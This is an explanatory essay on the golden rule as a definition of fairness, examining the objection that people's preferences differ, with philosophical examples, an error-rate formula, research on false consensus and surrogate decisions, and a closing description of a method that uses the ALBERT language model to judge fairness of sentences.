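# Defining fairness by what one would accept oneself, and the problem of differing preferences

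## What the definition says and what "accept" can mean

The golden rule is the principle that people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. It appears in ancient Chinese, Indian, Greek, Jewish and Christian writings. The philosopher Alan Tapper, in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, counts Hobbes, Locke, Mill and Darwin among its later admirers, though he himself thinks the rule is a failure. The rule can be used as a definition of fairness. Under this definition, the acceptance test, an act is fair if the person judging it would accept the same act from somebody else. The evaluator is the person who applies the test, usually the one about to act, and the recipient is the person the act is done to.

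The test often gives the answer people would expect. Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's car and thinks about returning it with an empty tank. He would be annoyed if she did that with his car, so by the test it is unfair to do it to her, and she would agree. Now suppose he plans a surprise birthday party for her with thirty guests. He would love a party like that, but she dreads being the centre of attention. The party still passes the test because only his reaction counts. George Bernard Shaw's joke that other people's tastes may differ describes this problem.

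In *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts*, Izzidien, Watson and colleagues (2021) define an act as fair "if I would be willing to accept it being done to myself". They wanted a standard simple enough for software to apply to sentences such as "the lawyer bribed the judge". They thought this one captured fairness at its most basic, whether the act is a procedure, a division of goods or a way of treating someone.

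The definition refers to what "I" would accept from others, or in its impersonal version what "one" would accept, but the person who does the accepting changes during the paper. At first it is the agent, who either would or would not wish the treatment for himself. In a discussion of nicknames, it is the recipient. John thinks "heffalump" is a funny thing for people to call him, but he shouldn't use it on someone who doesn't find it funny. When a criminal asks a judge to let him go because the judge would want the same in his place, part of the reply is that the rest of society would not want it, so onlookers count too. With racism, what counts is that individuals would "typically" not wish to be on the receiving end, so the person is a typical one, whatever the people involved think.

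All these people agree about the borrowed car, so the ambiguity does no harm there, but they disagree about the bribe. A crooked lawyer would happily take a bribe himself, so he would accept the act, and the judge who pocketed the money accepts it too. The test gives what is surely the right answer, that the bribe is unfair, only if it asks whether an onlooker or a typical member of the public would accept it. Still, the golden rule is about what the evaluator would accept. Tapper locates what is distinctive about the rule in the words "as you would be done by", and those words would be redundant if the recipient's acceptance settled the matter. So "the acceptance test" will mean the test of whether the evaluator would accept the act.

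### The golden rule and its near relations

The rule has a positive and a negative form. The Gospels of Matthew and Luke give the positive one: do to others as you would have them do to you. The negative form is older. In *The Analects*, a disciple asks Confucius for one word that could serve as a rule for a whole life. Confucius offers "reciprocity" (in James Legge's translation) and explains it: "What you do not want done to yourself, do not do to others." In a story from the Babylonian Talmud, which appears in the Posen Library's *The Patience of Hillel*, a gentile demands to learn the entire Torah from the sage Hillel while standing on one foot. Hillel tells him not to do to another what is hateful to himself, and says that the rest is interpretation. John J. Collins notes in *Love Your Neighbor* (2020) that similar Jewish wordings go back to the book of Tobit, in the second century BCE.

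The negative form seems only to forbid harm, while the positive form also requires people to help. Harry Gensler, a modern defender of the rule whose views Tapper reports, denies that there is a real difference, since anyone can reword a positive statement as a negative one. "Pull the drowning man out" becomes "do not leave him in the water". This rewording works only if leaving someone alone counts as doing something to him. The acceptance test is closer to the negative form, because it sorts acts into fair and unfair ones but leaves open which fair acts anyone has to perform. For example, the man with the car would love a surprise party, but it doesn't follow that he owes one to everyone on the street.

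Legge's word "reciprocity" is easily confused with exchanging favours. Tapper's example of two neighbours shows the difference. Flanders helps Simpson because he would like help himself, and Simpson takes the help and gives nothing back. If the two had agreed to trade favours, Simpson's default would release Flanders from the agreement. Under the golden rule Flanders must still help, because the rule depends only on what he wants, and he still wants neighbourly treatment. Tapper considers this a serious fault in the rule. Whether or not he is right, it distinguishes the rule from any practice of giving in return for what one gets.

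Retaliation depends on the past in the same way, since a person who hits back is responding to a blow. A related misreading of the golden rule, though, is close to the acceptance test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* describes people who take the rule to mean that anyone willing to put up with bad treatment may treat others the same way, and cites psychological research suggesting that children and adolescents arrive at such readings by themselves. Although this misreads the golden rule, it seems to describe the acceptance test accurately, at least if accepting an insult just means being able to take it. A thick-skinned man who can shrug off abuse would accept it, so the definition would count his abuse of others as fair.

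"Love your neighbour as yourself" is another distinct precept. It comes from Leviticus, where, according to Collins, it was one of many commandments about holding Israelite society together and not yet a universal principle. It is also far more demanding than the golden rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, loving a neighbour means identifying with that person's good, while the golden rule requires only equal treatment. Someone can therefore pass the acceptance test in dealing with a colleague he can't stand, because the test doesn't require him to love that colleague.

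### What counts as accepting

The old versions of the golden rule disagree about which attitude matters. Hillel's refers to what one hates, Confucius's to what one does not want, and the Gospels' to what one wants. There are many things people neither hate nor want, such as a neighbour's child practising the piano at noon, a long wait at a clinic, or a blunt answer. Accepting something falls somewhere between hating it and wanting it, and within that range "accept" can mean at least four different things.

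A person may accept an act by *wanting* it, or merely by *putting up with* it, as a tenant may put up with the noise of a piano without ever having agreed to it. He may also *consent* to it, which means giving an agreement that changes what the other person is allowed to do. He can consent to something he doesn't want, such as a root canal. Finally, he may *think it right*, meaning that he regards the treatment as what he is due, whether he likes it or not. For example, a driver may hate paying a parking fine that he thinks is correct.

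The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar list of possible meanings for "as you would have them do", and objects that philosophers tend to choose one without arguing for it. R. M. Hare, who built a general moral theory around the rule, switched between what we "wish" others would do and what we are "glad" they did as though these were the same, but people are sometimes sorry to get what they wished for, or glad of something they never wished for. Gensler, in a chapter also called *The Golden Rule*, settles on consent: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated" in the same situation. Izzidien and colleagues alternate between accepting and wishing.

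The choice between "wish" and "consent" changes how much the golden rule demands. Most people would *wish* for great kindness and generosity from others, so that reading points towards generosity. But if they had to give back whatever they asked for, the encyclopedia article suggests, they might *consent* only to mutual respect or minimal fairness, which makes the rule a sort of contract in which everybody hedges.

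The meaning of "accept" can also change the verdict on a single act, as a case of Tapper's shows. A man owes a friend $100. He asks himself how he would like to be treated if the friend owed *him* $100, and finds that he would be quite happy never to see the money again. So he concludes that he needn't pay. His reasoning works if accepting means wanting or putting up with. It also works if accepting means consenting, since he would gladly let his friend off. It fails if accepting means thinking right, because he can be relaxed about money and still believe that a debtor who has the cash ought to pay unless his creditor has let him off. As Tapper says, the right to waive a debt belongs to the creditor, not the debtor.

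Ruling out bad desires does not fix the other readings. Gensler excludes desires that are immoral, psychologically unhealthy or based on false information, but the debtor's indifference is none of these. It may come from generosity, or from not caring much about possessions.

So "think right" looks like the best reading, and it has some support among the rule's defenders. Neil Duxbury, who defends the golden rule as a principle of fairness and as a standard for judging laws and court decisions, reports that the main approach has been to detach the rule from what agents and recipients happen to desire. But this reading relies on the notion the test was supposed to define. If an act is fair when I would think it right for someone to do it to me, I need some idea of right treatment before I can apply the test. Tapper quotes the nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately, who said that the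 golden rule "presupposes that knowledge" and that people without any notion of justice could not apply it properly. The readings based on wanting and putting up with avoid this circularity, but they let the debtor keep the $100.

### Four ways in which people differ

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another, and it can rest on quite different things. The simplest is taste. In Gensler's stock example, a host who loves broccoli therefore serves it to guests who can't stand it. Nobody is mistaken about anything, and the host loses nothing by cooking something else.

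Other differences come from circumstance or need. Suppose a host offers a guest on crutches an attic room up four flights of stairs, which the host would be delighted to have himself. The two may have identical tastes, and the host would turn the room down too if he had a broken leg. This is why Gensler's version includes the words "in the same situation". Those words are enough to handle the crutches example, but they handle the broccoli example only if a person's situation includes their likes and dislikes, which is a much larger assumption.

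Attitudes to risk are easy to overlook because two people can agree about every certain outcome and still disagree about a gamble. Ann and Ben both prefer $1,000 to $400, and $400 to nothing. But Ann would rather toss a coin for $1,000 or nothing than take a sure $400, and Ben would rather take the $400. If Ann manages Ben's savings, she may invest them in a way she would accept for her own money but that leaves Ben worried about the risk.

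People with moral or religious convictions believe that they are right, so they can't be expected to set those convictions aside as a good host sets aside his own taste in food. In *Moby-Dick* the narrator, Ishmael, wonders whether to join his friend Queequeg in pagan worship. He would want Queequeg to join him in Presbyterian worship, so he decides that he must worship Queequeg's idol. Izzidien and colleagues disagree, because they think Ishmael wants people to invite him to the *correct* form of prayer and so ought to invite Queequeg to Presbyterianism. That may be right, but Queequeg can reason in the same way and invite Ishmael to worship the idol.

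It isn't always clear whether a preference is a taste or a conviction. Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited* describes a man whose brother has died in an accident and whose elderly mother asks for news of the brother. Some people in her place would want the truth and some would not. Her preference may come from her temperament, her frailty, or a belief that lying to someone insults that person's dignity. Her son could know what she would prefer without knowing the reason for it. The reason matters because going along with a taste is usually easy, while going along with a conviction may require the evaluator to do what he thinks is wrong.

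### Definition, necessary condition or rule of thumb

How serious a counterexample is depends on what the test is for. A *definition* of fairness must include only acts the evaluator would accept, and it must also count every such act as fair. Taken literally, the "if" in Izzidien and colleagues' wording gives only the second requirement. But they sort acts into fair and unfair and speak of using the rule for "defining an act as fair or unfair", so they need both. Their paper's title, however, uses the word "heuristic", which means a rule of thumb.

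As a *necessary condition*, the test is weaker. It says that an act is unfair if the evaluator would not accept it, but not that an act is fair if he would. The word "only" makes Gensler's formula a necessary condition. The $100 debt refutes the definition but not the necessary condition, because it shows only that an unfair act can pass the test. A counterexample to the necessary condition must be a fair act that the evaluator would not accept. The birthday example provides one when reversed. The woman who dreads parties organises one for her neighbour, who will be thrilled. She would not accept such a party herself, yet she has done him no wrong. This case counts against both the necessary condition and the definition.

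Neither case is much of an objection to a *rule of thumb*, which only has to be right often enough to be useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the golden rule as having always been a rule of this kind. On its account, the rule developed in small groups that already shared most of their norms, it survives mainly in questions that parents ask children ("How would you feel if?"), and its worst faults appear when philosophers such as Hare and Marcus Singer try to make it a universal principle. One unwanted party doesn't count against a rule of thumb, though a long series of them would.

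The length of the run depends on how much people differ. Tapper thinks that human values are largely common, and cites a study of ethnographic records from 60 societies that found support for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours and dividing disputed resources. The study is decent evidence that people agree about empty petrol tanks, but little evidence that they agree about parties, because people who all approve of sharing can still want very different things on their birthdays.

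Tapper also has an objection that works the other way round, against the rule of thumb but not the definition. He argues that even where tastes and values match, someone who wants to help can usually see what the other person needs by looking at that person's situation, so consulting his own wishes adds nothing. If that is right, the golden rule is not much use as practical advice. It could still be correct as a definition, even if nobody ever consults it before acting.

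## The objection that people's preferences differ

The unwanted birthday party is a counterexample to the acceptance test, but a counterexample doesn't show which step in the reasoning has gone wrong. The same objection can take the form of an argument:

1. The acceptance test consults the evaluator's preferences.
2. Whether an act is fair to the recipient depends at least partly on the recipient's preferences.
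3. The evaluator's preferences and the recipient's can differ.
4. So the test can give the wrong verdict.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow yet. The words "partly" and "can" leave open the possibility that whenever two people disagree, something other than the recipient's preference settles what is fair. To rule this out, the second premise has to mean that the recipient's preference decides what is fair for some acts, and the third has to mean that people can disagree about those same acts. Haircuts show that both are true. A customer who wants short hair would welcome having a ponytail cut off, but the same cut would wrong a customer who wanted a trim, and the barber's own preference may match neither customer's.

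### Whether the test has to consult preferences

Most defenders of the golden rule have tried to detach it from what people happen to desire, which amounts to denying the first premise. The English clergyman John Goodman did this in *The Golden Rule, or, The Royal Law of Equity Explained* (1688). He points out that a drunkard could use the rule to justify leading other men into drink, since he is content to have them do the same to him. An adulterer might be willing to give his neighbour the same freedom he takes for himself. A skilful cheat would let others cheat him if they could, provided that he could cheat them without interference.

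Goodman answers by restricting the rule in two ways. First, the rule is a measure and not a law, so people can use it to decide how much to do only once they know that the kind of act is permissible. A man who already knows that charity is good can use it to decide how much to give a poor neighbour, but a man planning revenge must first find some law that allows revenge at all. Second, anyone using the rule must ask what he would think the other person *bound* to do for him, which may be much less than he would wish for. A very poor man might wish for a rich neighbour's whole surplus, which would end his poverty for good. But he wouldn't think the neighbour sinned by giving less, because he wouldn't think it a sin in himself if he were rich. Similarly, a murderer who would love a pardon can't conclude that the king owes him one.

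These restrictions exclude the drunkard and the cheat, but most of the moral questions must be settled before anyone can apply the rule. Leibniz makes this complaint in *New Essays*, a dialogue he wrote in reply to Locke. We would all take more than our share if we had our way, he says, and he asks whether we therefore ought to give others more than theirs. A defender may say that the rule applies only to a just will. Leibniz replies that the rule then can't serve as a standard, because it "needs a standard" itself. Goodman's second restriction has the same problem, and Whately's remark that the rule presupposes a knowledge of justice applies to it too.

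The restriction doesn't remove differences between people either. A conviction about what is due is still a preference in the broad sense, and people's convictions differ. Take a rich man who sincerely believes that nobody owes anything to the able-bodied poor. He would think the same if he were poor and able-bodied, so on Goodman's version he may keep all his money. Goodman would presumably say that this man's conscience is mistaken. But then the verdict comes from a *correct* conscience, and the rich man can't discover that verdict by consulting his own. As long as the evaluator has to use his own judgment, the first premise seems to hold.

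### How far fairness depends on the recipient

The objection depends most on its second premise, and there is a decent case for rejecting it. Someone could agree that an unwanted party is thoughtless but deny that it is *unfair*. Tapper's distinction between what justice and cooperation require of a good person and what a good person freely gives out of benevolence would support this. Parties and dinners are matters of benevolence. If all the counterexamples were, they would show that the test is a poor guide to kindness, which it isn't meant to be.

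Differing preferences can matter even in central questions of fairness, such as how to divide burdens. Suppose two flatmates need to divide the chores. One hates cooking and doesn't mind cleaning the bathroom, so he draws up a rota in which he cooks and his flatmate cleans the bathroom. He thinks he has generously taken the worse job, but she enjoys cooking and finds the bathroom revolting. The rota passes the acceptance test because he would happily clean the bathroom himself, yet it gives her the job she finds much worse. It is hard to see how to judge whether the rota is fair without knowing what she thinks of the two jobs.

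Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the premise some theoretical support. Kant argues that treating people as ends in themselves means adopting their ends as one's own as far as possible, and not just leaving them alone. Those ends are the other person's, so someone who wants to further his neighbour's happiness has to start from what she thinks would make her happy.

Goodman, on the other hand, thinks the rule's ability to ignore what the recipient wants is an advantage. A greedy neighbour may want more than is fit. Goodman's remedy is to imagine being in his place, ask what it would be fair to want there, and give him that and no more. Goodman is right about greedy neighbours, since a dinner guest who would like to keep the silver has no claim to it. But this only refutes the premise that fairness depends *wholly* on the recipient, and the argument against the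 acceptance test needs only the weaker premise that it depends partly on the recipient. The philosopher Huang Yong comes close to holding the stronger view. According to Brys (2024), in *Zhuangzi's "Difference Stories" and Patient Moral Relativism*, Huang takes an action to be right or wrong relative to the standard of the person who receives it, as long as that person's desires are rational.

Brys also distinguishes two readings of the premise. The recipient's wishes might themselves make an act right, or they might only be a reliable guide to whatever does, such as her wellbeing. Which reading is true matters little to the present argument. Even if the party is wrong because it makes her miserable, the man who loves parties can't detect her misery by consulting his own feelings.

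### The marquis and the seabird

Hardly anyone would deny the third premise, though Goodman leans the other way. He bases the golden rule on the sameness of human beings, who he says have the same creator, the same faculties and the same reason throughout the world. He adds that the rich may become poor and the poor rich, so everyone has cause to consider the other's position. All of this could be true of the man who loves parties and the neighbour who dreads them. A change of fortune might give him her house and her job, but it wouldn't necessarily make him dread parties.

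In *Maxims for Revolutionists* (1903), Shaw reverses the golden rule because other people's "tastes may not be the same." That possibility is enough for the third premise. But differing tastes show at most that this rule has exceptions, so they don't support Shaw's final maxim on the subject, that there are no golden rules.

*Perfect Enjoyment*, a chapter of the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* (Legge's translation, Chinese Text Project), tells a much older story about a host who misjudges his guest's tastes. A seabird lands outside the capital of Lu, and the marquis brings it to the ancestral temple and gives it a banquet of ox, sheep and pig, with ceremonial music. The bird eats and drinks nothing and dies after three days. The marquis was trying to nourish it with "what he used for himself", but it needed forests, rivers and small fish. The storyteller adds that fish live in water and men die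 in it, so creatures with different constitutions have different likes and dislikes.

Huang reads this as a moral lesson about judging acts by the recipient's standard. Brys disagrees, and the text seems to support him. The passage says only that a banquet is no way to nourish a bird, and nothing in it condemns the marquis morally. The context also supports Brys's reading. Confucius tells the story to explain why he is worried about a disciple who has gone to lecture the ruler of another state about ancient sages. He expects the lectures to fail, as the banquet did. So the story is good evidence for the third premise, but it doesn't establish the second, since a person can be bad at helping without being unfair.

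Still, the story shows how little good intentions help. The marquis spared no expense and gave the bird what he would have most enjoyed, but it would have been better off if he had taken no interest in it.

### False permission and false prohibition

When the evaluator and the recipient disagree, the test can permit an act that the evaluator would accept but the recipient would not (a *false permission*), or forbid an act that the recipient would accept but the evaluator would not (a *false prohibition*). The man with the borrowed car and his neighbour who hates parties provide an example of every combination.

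| | Recipient would accept the act | Recipient would not accept the act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator would accept the act | Correct permission: he returns her car with a full tank | False permission: he throws her a surprise party |
| Evaluator would not accept the act | False prohibition: she may not throw him a surprise party | Correct prohibition: he may not return her car with an empty tank |

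The table treats the recipient's acceptance as the right answer. That is reasonable for parties, but not for greedy guests or for some injuries people agree to.

People sometimes recommend the negative form of the golden rule as safer. Under the positive form, the party lover should invite the thirty guests. The negative form only identifies acts to avoid, so it doesn't require him to invite them, and it never certifies any act as fair. In that sense it removes false permissions. But it doesn't forbid the party either, so his neighbour may still come home to a house full of people.

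The negative form does not remove any of the false prohibitions. Holding back is safe only when the recipient doesn't need anything, so false prohibitions can do far more harm than those in the table, the worst of which makes a man miss a party. Suppose a surgeon would refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even to save her own life. If she follows the negative rule, she must not give blood to a patient who is bleeding to death and begging for it.

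Kant found a different fault in the negative form, in a footnote where he dismisses the rule as trivial and mentions the criminal who could turn it against his judge. Many people, he says, would gladly agree that others should not help them if this excused them from helping others. The negative rule permits such a man to refuse help because he would accept being refused it himself. He needn't have unusual tastes. Like anyone else, he would probably enjoy being helped without having to help in return, but he has compared the help he expects to receive with the help he would have to give, and he would rather do without both. A rich, healthy man is more likely to reach this conclusion than his sick neighbour.

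Kant argues that the negative rule can't be the whole of morality, because it contains no basis for the duty to help. If people treated it as the whole of morality, everything it failed to forbid would be allowed, and all the false permissions would come back.

### How often the test would be wrong

The argument so far shows only that errors are possible. How common they are depends on how many people would accept the act and how closely the evaluator resembles the recipient. Suppose a share *p* of people would accept a certain act, and the answers of a randomly drawn evaluator and recipient have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one person's answer gives no information about the other's, and if *r* is 1, they always agree.

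Score acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. Each person's score has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the probability that both accept is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). The evaluator accepts with probability *p* overall. Subtracting the cases in which both accept leaves the cases in which only the evaluator does:

*p* − *p*² − *rp*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

This is the rate of false permissions. The same subtraction for the recipient gives the same rate of false prohibitions, so the total probability of error is

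2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0, an act that 99% of people would accept gives an error rate of 1.98%. At 90% acceptance the rate is 18%, and at 50% acceptance it is 50%, which is no better than chance. These numbers illustrate the formula and don't measure anyone's actual preferences. A positive correlation lowers the error rates. If the evaluator and recipient are old friends and *r* is 0.5, every rate is halved.

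The 18% is worse than it looks. When 90% of people would accept an act, an evaluator who ignored his own feelings and always permitted it would be wrong only 10% of the time. Consulting himself does harm, because whenever he belongs to the unusual tenth he forbids something that most recipients would be happy with. For the test to beat the simple policy of going along with the majority, *r* would have to be above about 0.44. (Of course, he can only follow the majority if he knows what the majority accepts.)

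The assumption of a random draw also favors the test. People don't consider acts at random, and those who think of doing something to others often like it themselves. Suppose that only 10% of people would accept a certain kind of practical joke. The formula again gives 18%. But the people planning such jokes are mostly people who would accept them, and for them the chance that a random victim would not accept the joke is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which is 90% when *r* is 0. The overall rate is much lower only because it includes all the people who would never play the joke.

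Nor does the formula take account of how bad the errors are. An unwanted dinner and a refused transfusion each count as one.

### When people want the same things

Tapper thinks the objection from differing preferences is "limited in its scope". It would fail if people's tastes and values didn't differ at all, and the golden rule would still have some application even if they differed radically. For the objection to succeed completely, he says, people would have to have no values or tastes in common. This is a fair reply if the golden rule is a rule of thumb. Almost nobody wants an empty petrol tank, for example, and when *p* is near 0 or 1 the test rarely goes wrong. But the reply doesn't save a definition, because a critic can refute a definition with a single counterexample, such as a flatmate with a revolting bathroom.

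Another version of the objection doesn't depend on how often people disagree. The crude version, as Tapper calls it, is the case of the host who serves broccoli to guests who hate it. The more sophisticated complaint is that the rule has no place for legitimate differences in values. Suppose the host's guest loves broccoli as much as he does. The dinner is a success, but he would have served the same dish if she had hated it. Shared tastes make the test's verdicts correct, but the recipient's preferences still play no part in them. Tapper doesn't say whether he thinks this complaint is sound. It seems a reasonable one to make against a definition, which is supposed to say what an act's fairness consists in.

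He would rather set differences aside and ask how well the rule works when people agree. He answers with the example of the man with the $100 debt, which at first looks like the example of the host with the broccoli. The man has assumed that his friend is as relaxed about money as he is. If that were his only mistake, he could correct it by finding out what his friend wants.

But suppose the friend really is just as relaxed. He would hardly notice if the $100 were never repaid, although he hasn't said so or forgiven the debt. The two men's preferences now match perfectly, so *r* equals 1 and the formula gives an error rate of zero, but the debtor still owes $100. Tapper argues that this is because obligations have an objectivity that the golden rule doesn't account for, so what the debtor would want in his friend's position is irrelevant to what he owes.

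The broccoli case can't show this, because the host was right that somebody's taste should decide the menu and was wrong only about whose. Nobody's taste decides whether the debt exists. The friend can waive it, but being easygoing doesn't count as waiving it. Leibniz's question about shares is similar, because nearly everyone would like more than their share, so differing preferences aren't the problem. The case of Goodman's drunkard is similar too, if his companion is just as keen to get drunk.

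Replacing the evaluator's preferences with the recipient's would therefore resolve only some of these cases, including those of the seabird and the chores. Whether it would resolve the debt case depends on what "accept" means. If the friend accepts non-payment just by not minding it, the debtor can keep the money under the revised test, as he could under the old one. If accepting means consenting, the debtor has to ask. Until he does, his friend could change his mind and request the $100, and the debtor would have no good reason to refuse.

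## How well one's own preferences predict another person's

Someone who applies the acceptance test is in effect guessing that the recipient would react to an act as he would. He could allow for the possibility that they differ, but the evidence suggests that people do this badly.

### Seeing too much agreement

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford undergraduates short stories that each ended in a choice. In one story, a man tells a shopper that a crew has filmed the shopper praising a supermarket, and asks for a signed release so that the film can appear in a commercial. The students estimated how many of their peers would sign and then said what they would do themselves. Those who would sign estimated 76% on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57%. The actual share who would sign was 66%. The estimates differed in the same direction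 in all four stories, by an average of about 17 percentage points. The false consensus effect is this tendency for people to think their own choice is more common than people who choose the opposite think it is.

The name is slightly misleading, because the effect doesn't require anyone to overestimate how many people agree with them. In another story, students could write their term papers alone or in groups of three with a shared grade. The 80% who chose to work alone guessed that only 67% of their peers would do the same. The 20% who preferred groups guessed that 54% of their peers did too, so a small minority believed it was the majority. Some of this may be caution, since anyone who is unsure will guess near the middle, which is much too high for a person in a small minority. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for the acceptance test, because the people whose reactions are the worst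 guide to everyone else's are also the ones who most overestimate how many others share them.

Choices in stories have no real consequences, so Ross and colleagues also tested a real choice. They asked 80 students who had come for an experiment to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Anyone could refuse and still get the course credit. The students who agreed thought that 62% of others would agree, while those who refused thought that only 33% would. Exactly half of the students asked to wear the "Repent" board refused, but those who refused guessed that 77% of their peers would do the same.

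The students also rated the personalities of two supposed earlier participants, one who had worn the board and one who had refused. Students who had agreed to wear it drew about equally strong conclusions about both, but those who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer than about the other refuser. This tendency could make the acceptance test hard to correct from experience. When the neighbour hates her surprise party, the man who threw it may decide that she is peculiar and go on trusting his own reactions as a guide to everyone else's.

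For simple tastes the effect looks weaker. In a separate questionnaire, students who preferred brown bread thought that about 53% of college students shared their preference, while those who preferred white bread put the figure at 37%. That gap is large, but the average across five questions about preferences, which also covered films, company, sport and city life, was only about 6 points.

Part of the problem is that people answering the same question may be picturing different things. The experiments in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* found larger false consensus effects when a question was general than when it was specific. Participants who made different choices also tended to interpret the options differently. The man and his neighbour might disagree less about a party if both imagined the same thirty guests. *Support Models of Social Projection* (2016) adds that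 people discount the options they like less when a description groups those options together, and project their own preferences much less when it lists them separately. So the man might do better to compare the party with a dinner for two, a day at the coast and a card through the letterbox than with "something else". This is an easy improvement to the test, but it can't help when both people picture the party clearly and still disagree about it.

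### When it makes sense to project

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that much of people's tendency to assume others share their preferences isn't a mistake. If a preference is common, any given person is more likely to have it, so finding one person who has it, even oneself, is evidence that it is common. Dawes (1999) complains that even some professional researchers miss this symmetry.

The size of the inference can be surprising. Suppose a man knows nothing about how common a preference is, so that every share *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to him. Then he notices that he has the preference himself. Before he looked, the probability that he had it was the average value of *p*, which is 1/2. The probability that he and the next person both had it was the average value of *p*², which is 1/3. So the probability that the next person has it, given that he does, is

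(1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3.

By the same reasoning, someone who lacks the preference should put the next person's chance of having it at 1/3. These figures are very close to the 62% and 33% that the Stanford students gave for the sandwich board. The students presumably knew something about their classmates, so the match may be partly luck. Still, both groups could be reasoning well from their own preferences, even though their estimates differ by 29 points.

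The calculation also gives the acceptance test some credit. For a man in complete ignorance, his own preference is wrong about the next person one time in three, while tossing a coin is wrong half the time. If he could find out which preference most people had and always go by that, he would be wrong one time in four. (These are the averages over all values of *p* of 2*p*(1 − *p*), the error rate for strangers, and of the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.)

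His own preference should count for much less once he has other information. If *k* out of *n* people have the preference, counting himself, the same assumptions give the next person a chance of

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

If he has the preference and one randomly chosen person lacks it, the two cancel out and the estimate is 1/2. If twenty other people all have it, the estimate is 96% if he has it too and 91% if he doesn't. So his own preference moves the estimate by 33 percentage points when it is all he knows, but by only about 4 when he also knows that twenty others have the preference.

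People don't seem to make this adjustment. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry". The students then estimated how many adults would agree with each statement, and Krueger and Clement compared the estimates with the figures in the inventory's manual. Their theory follows Hoch's (1987) *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, which argues that people should usually estimate better by projecting their own answers onto others, because most people are in the majority more often than not.

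Projecting their own answers onto others did make the students' estimates more accurate, though the estimates were still poor. Their correlation with the true percentages was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. But the students also projected too much, overestimating agreement more for statements they agreed with themselves. Neither warning them about this bias beforehand nor showing them the true percentage after every estimate eliminated it, although the feedback did make their estimates somewhat more accurate overall.

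One of the statements was "I like to be with a crowd who play jokes on one another". According to the manual, 24% of people agree. The students who agreed thought that 56% of people would, and even those who disagreed thought that 41% would. So the people most likely to play practical jokes also overestimate the most how many others enjoy them.

Someone predicting other people's preferences would ideally rely on his own more if they were typical and less if they were unusual. In this experiment, the correlation between how typical students' answers were and how much the students relied on them to predict others' answers was 0.003. Students with unusual answers relied on their own about as much as typical students did, probably because they didn't know their answers were unusual.

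In a second experiment, 97 students said whether "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" was true of them, and learned how one other student, supposedly picked at random, had answered. When the two answers differed, they should have cancelled out, so students who agreed with the statement should have made the same estimate as students who disagreed. Instead, those who agreed estimated that 59% of people would agree, while those who disagreed estimated 47%. The students gave their own answer more than twice as much weight as the other person's. They did expect the other person's estimate to lean towards that person's own answer, so they understood the bias in others. In a third experiment, the bias persisted even when students had answers from twenty randomly chosen people who all agreed with each other.

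Dawes is right that one's own preference is a sensible place to start when predicting another person's. But an evaluator who loves parties and has heard his neighbour complain about them will probably give the complaint too little weight, even though it is much better evidence of the neighbour's preference than his own taste is.

### Imagining, asking and knowing someone well

Such an evaluator is usually advised to imagine himself in the other person's position. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, argue that when the other person is in a different emotional situation, this takes two judgments. People first predict what they would want or do in that situation, then adjust the prediction for how they think the other person differs from them. Either judgment can be wrong. In particular, people underestimate how much fear of embarrassment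 affects others. For example, a man sitting calmly at home may wrongly predict that he wouldn't mind giving an unplanned speech to thirty guests. If he then predicts how his neighbour would feel about giving the speech, he starts from a mistake about himself.

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to take someone's perspective makes them more accurate. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies, and predicting which activities a spouse would enjoy. Most people expected the instruction to help, but the experiments found no consistent improvement, and if anything accuracy fell slightly. The instruction did make people rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In a final experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy, while only imagining their perspective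 did not. This makes sense if the problem is a lack of information, because an evaluator who imagines his neighbour's perspective can draw only on what he already believes about her. If he wrongly believes that she enjoys surprises, he will imagine her enjoying one.

The stakes are much higher in medicine, where doctors often ask a relative what treatment a patient would have wanted when the patient is too ill to decide. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, most of them close family. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better, and neither did those who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient beforehand.

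That last result seems to conflict with the finding that talking helps. The difference is probably that the couples in the conversation experiment could discuss the exact questions they would have to answer. After a family conversation about not wanting to be kept alive on machines, a daughter may still not know whether her father would accept antibiotics for pneumonia after a stroke.

Relatives also project their own wishes onto patients. Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, asked surrogates what they would want for themselves and what the patient would want. Their predictions resembled their own wishes more closely than the patient's. Most of their errors came from projecting, but projecting was also right more often than predicting the opposite of their own wishes, as Dawes's argument would lead one to expect.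 A son who applies the acceptance test to his mother's treatment has some reason to do so, but he would be wrong fairly often and might mistake his own wishes for hers.

### Filling in the blank

Izzidien and colleagues wanted software to apply the acceptance test, but software has no preferences of its own. They used ALBERT, a language model trained on English text to predict hidden words. Given "Paris is the (blank) of France", it predicts "capital".

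To judge "the man murdered the police officer", the method proceeds as follows:

1. Take the person who acts, here the man, and turn him into the person acted on, which gives "a man would (blank) like to be murdered".
2. Ask ALBERT for the most probable missing word. It suggests "not".
3. Classify the act as unfair if the word is negative, such as "not" or "never", and as fair if it is positive, such as "always" or "definitely".

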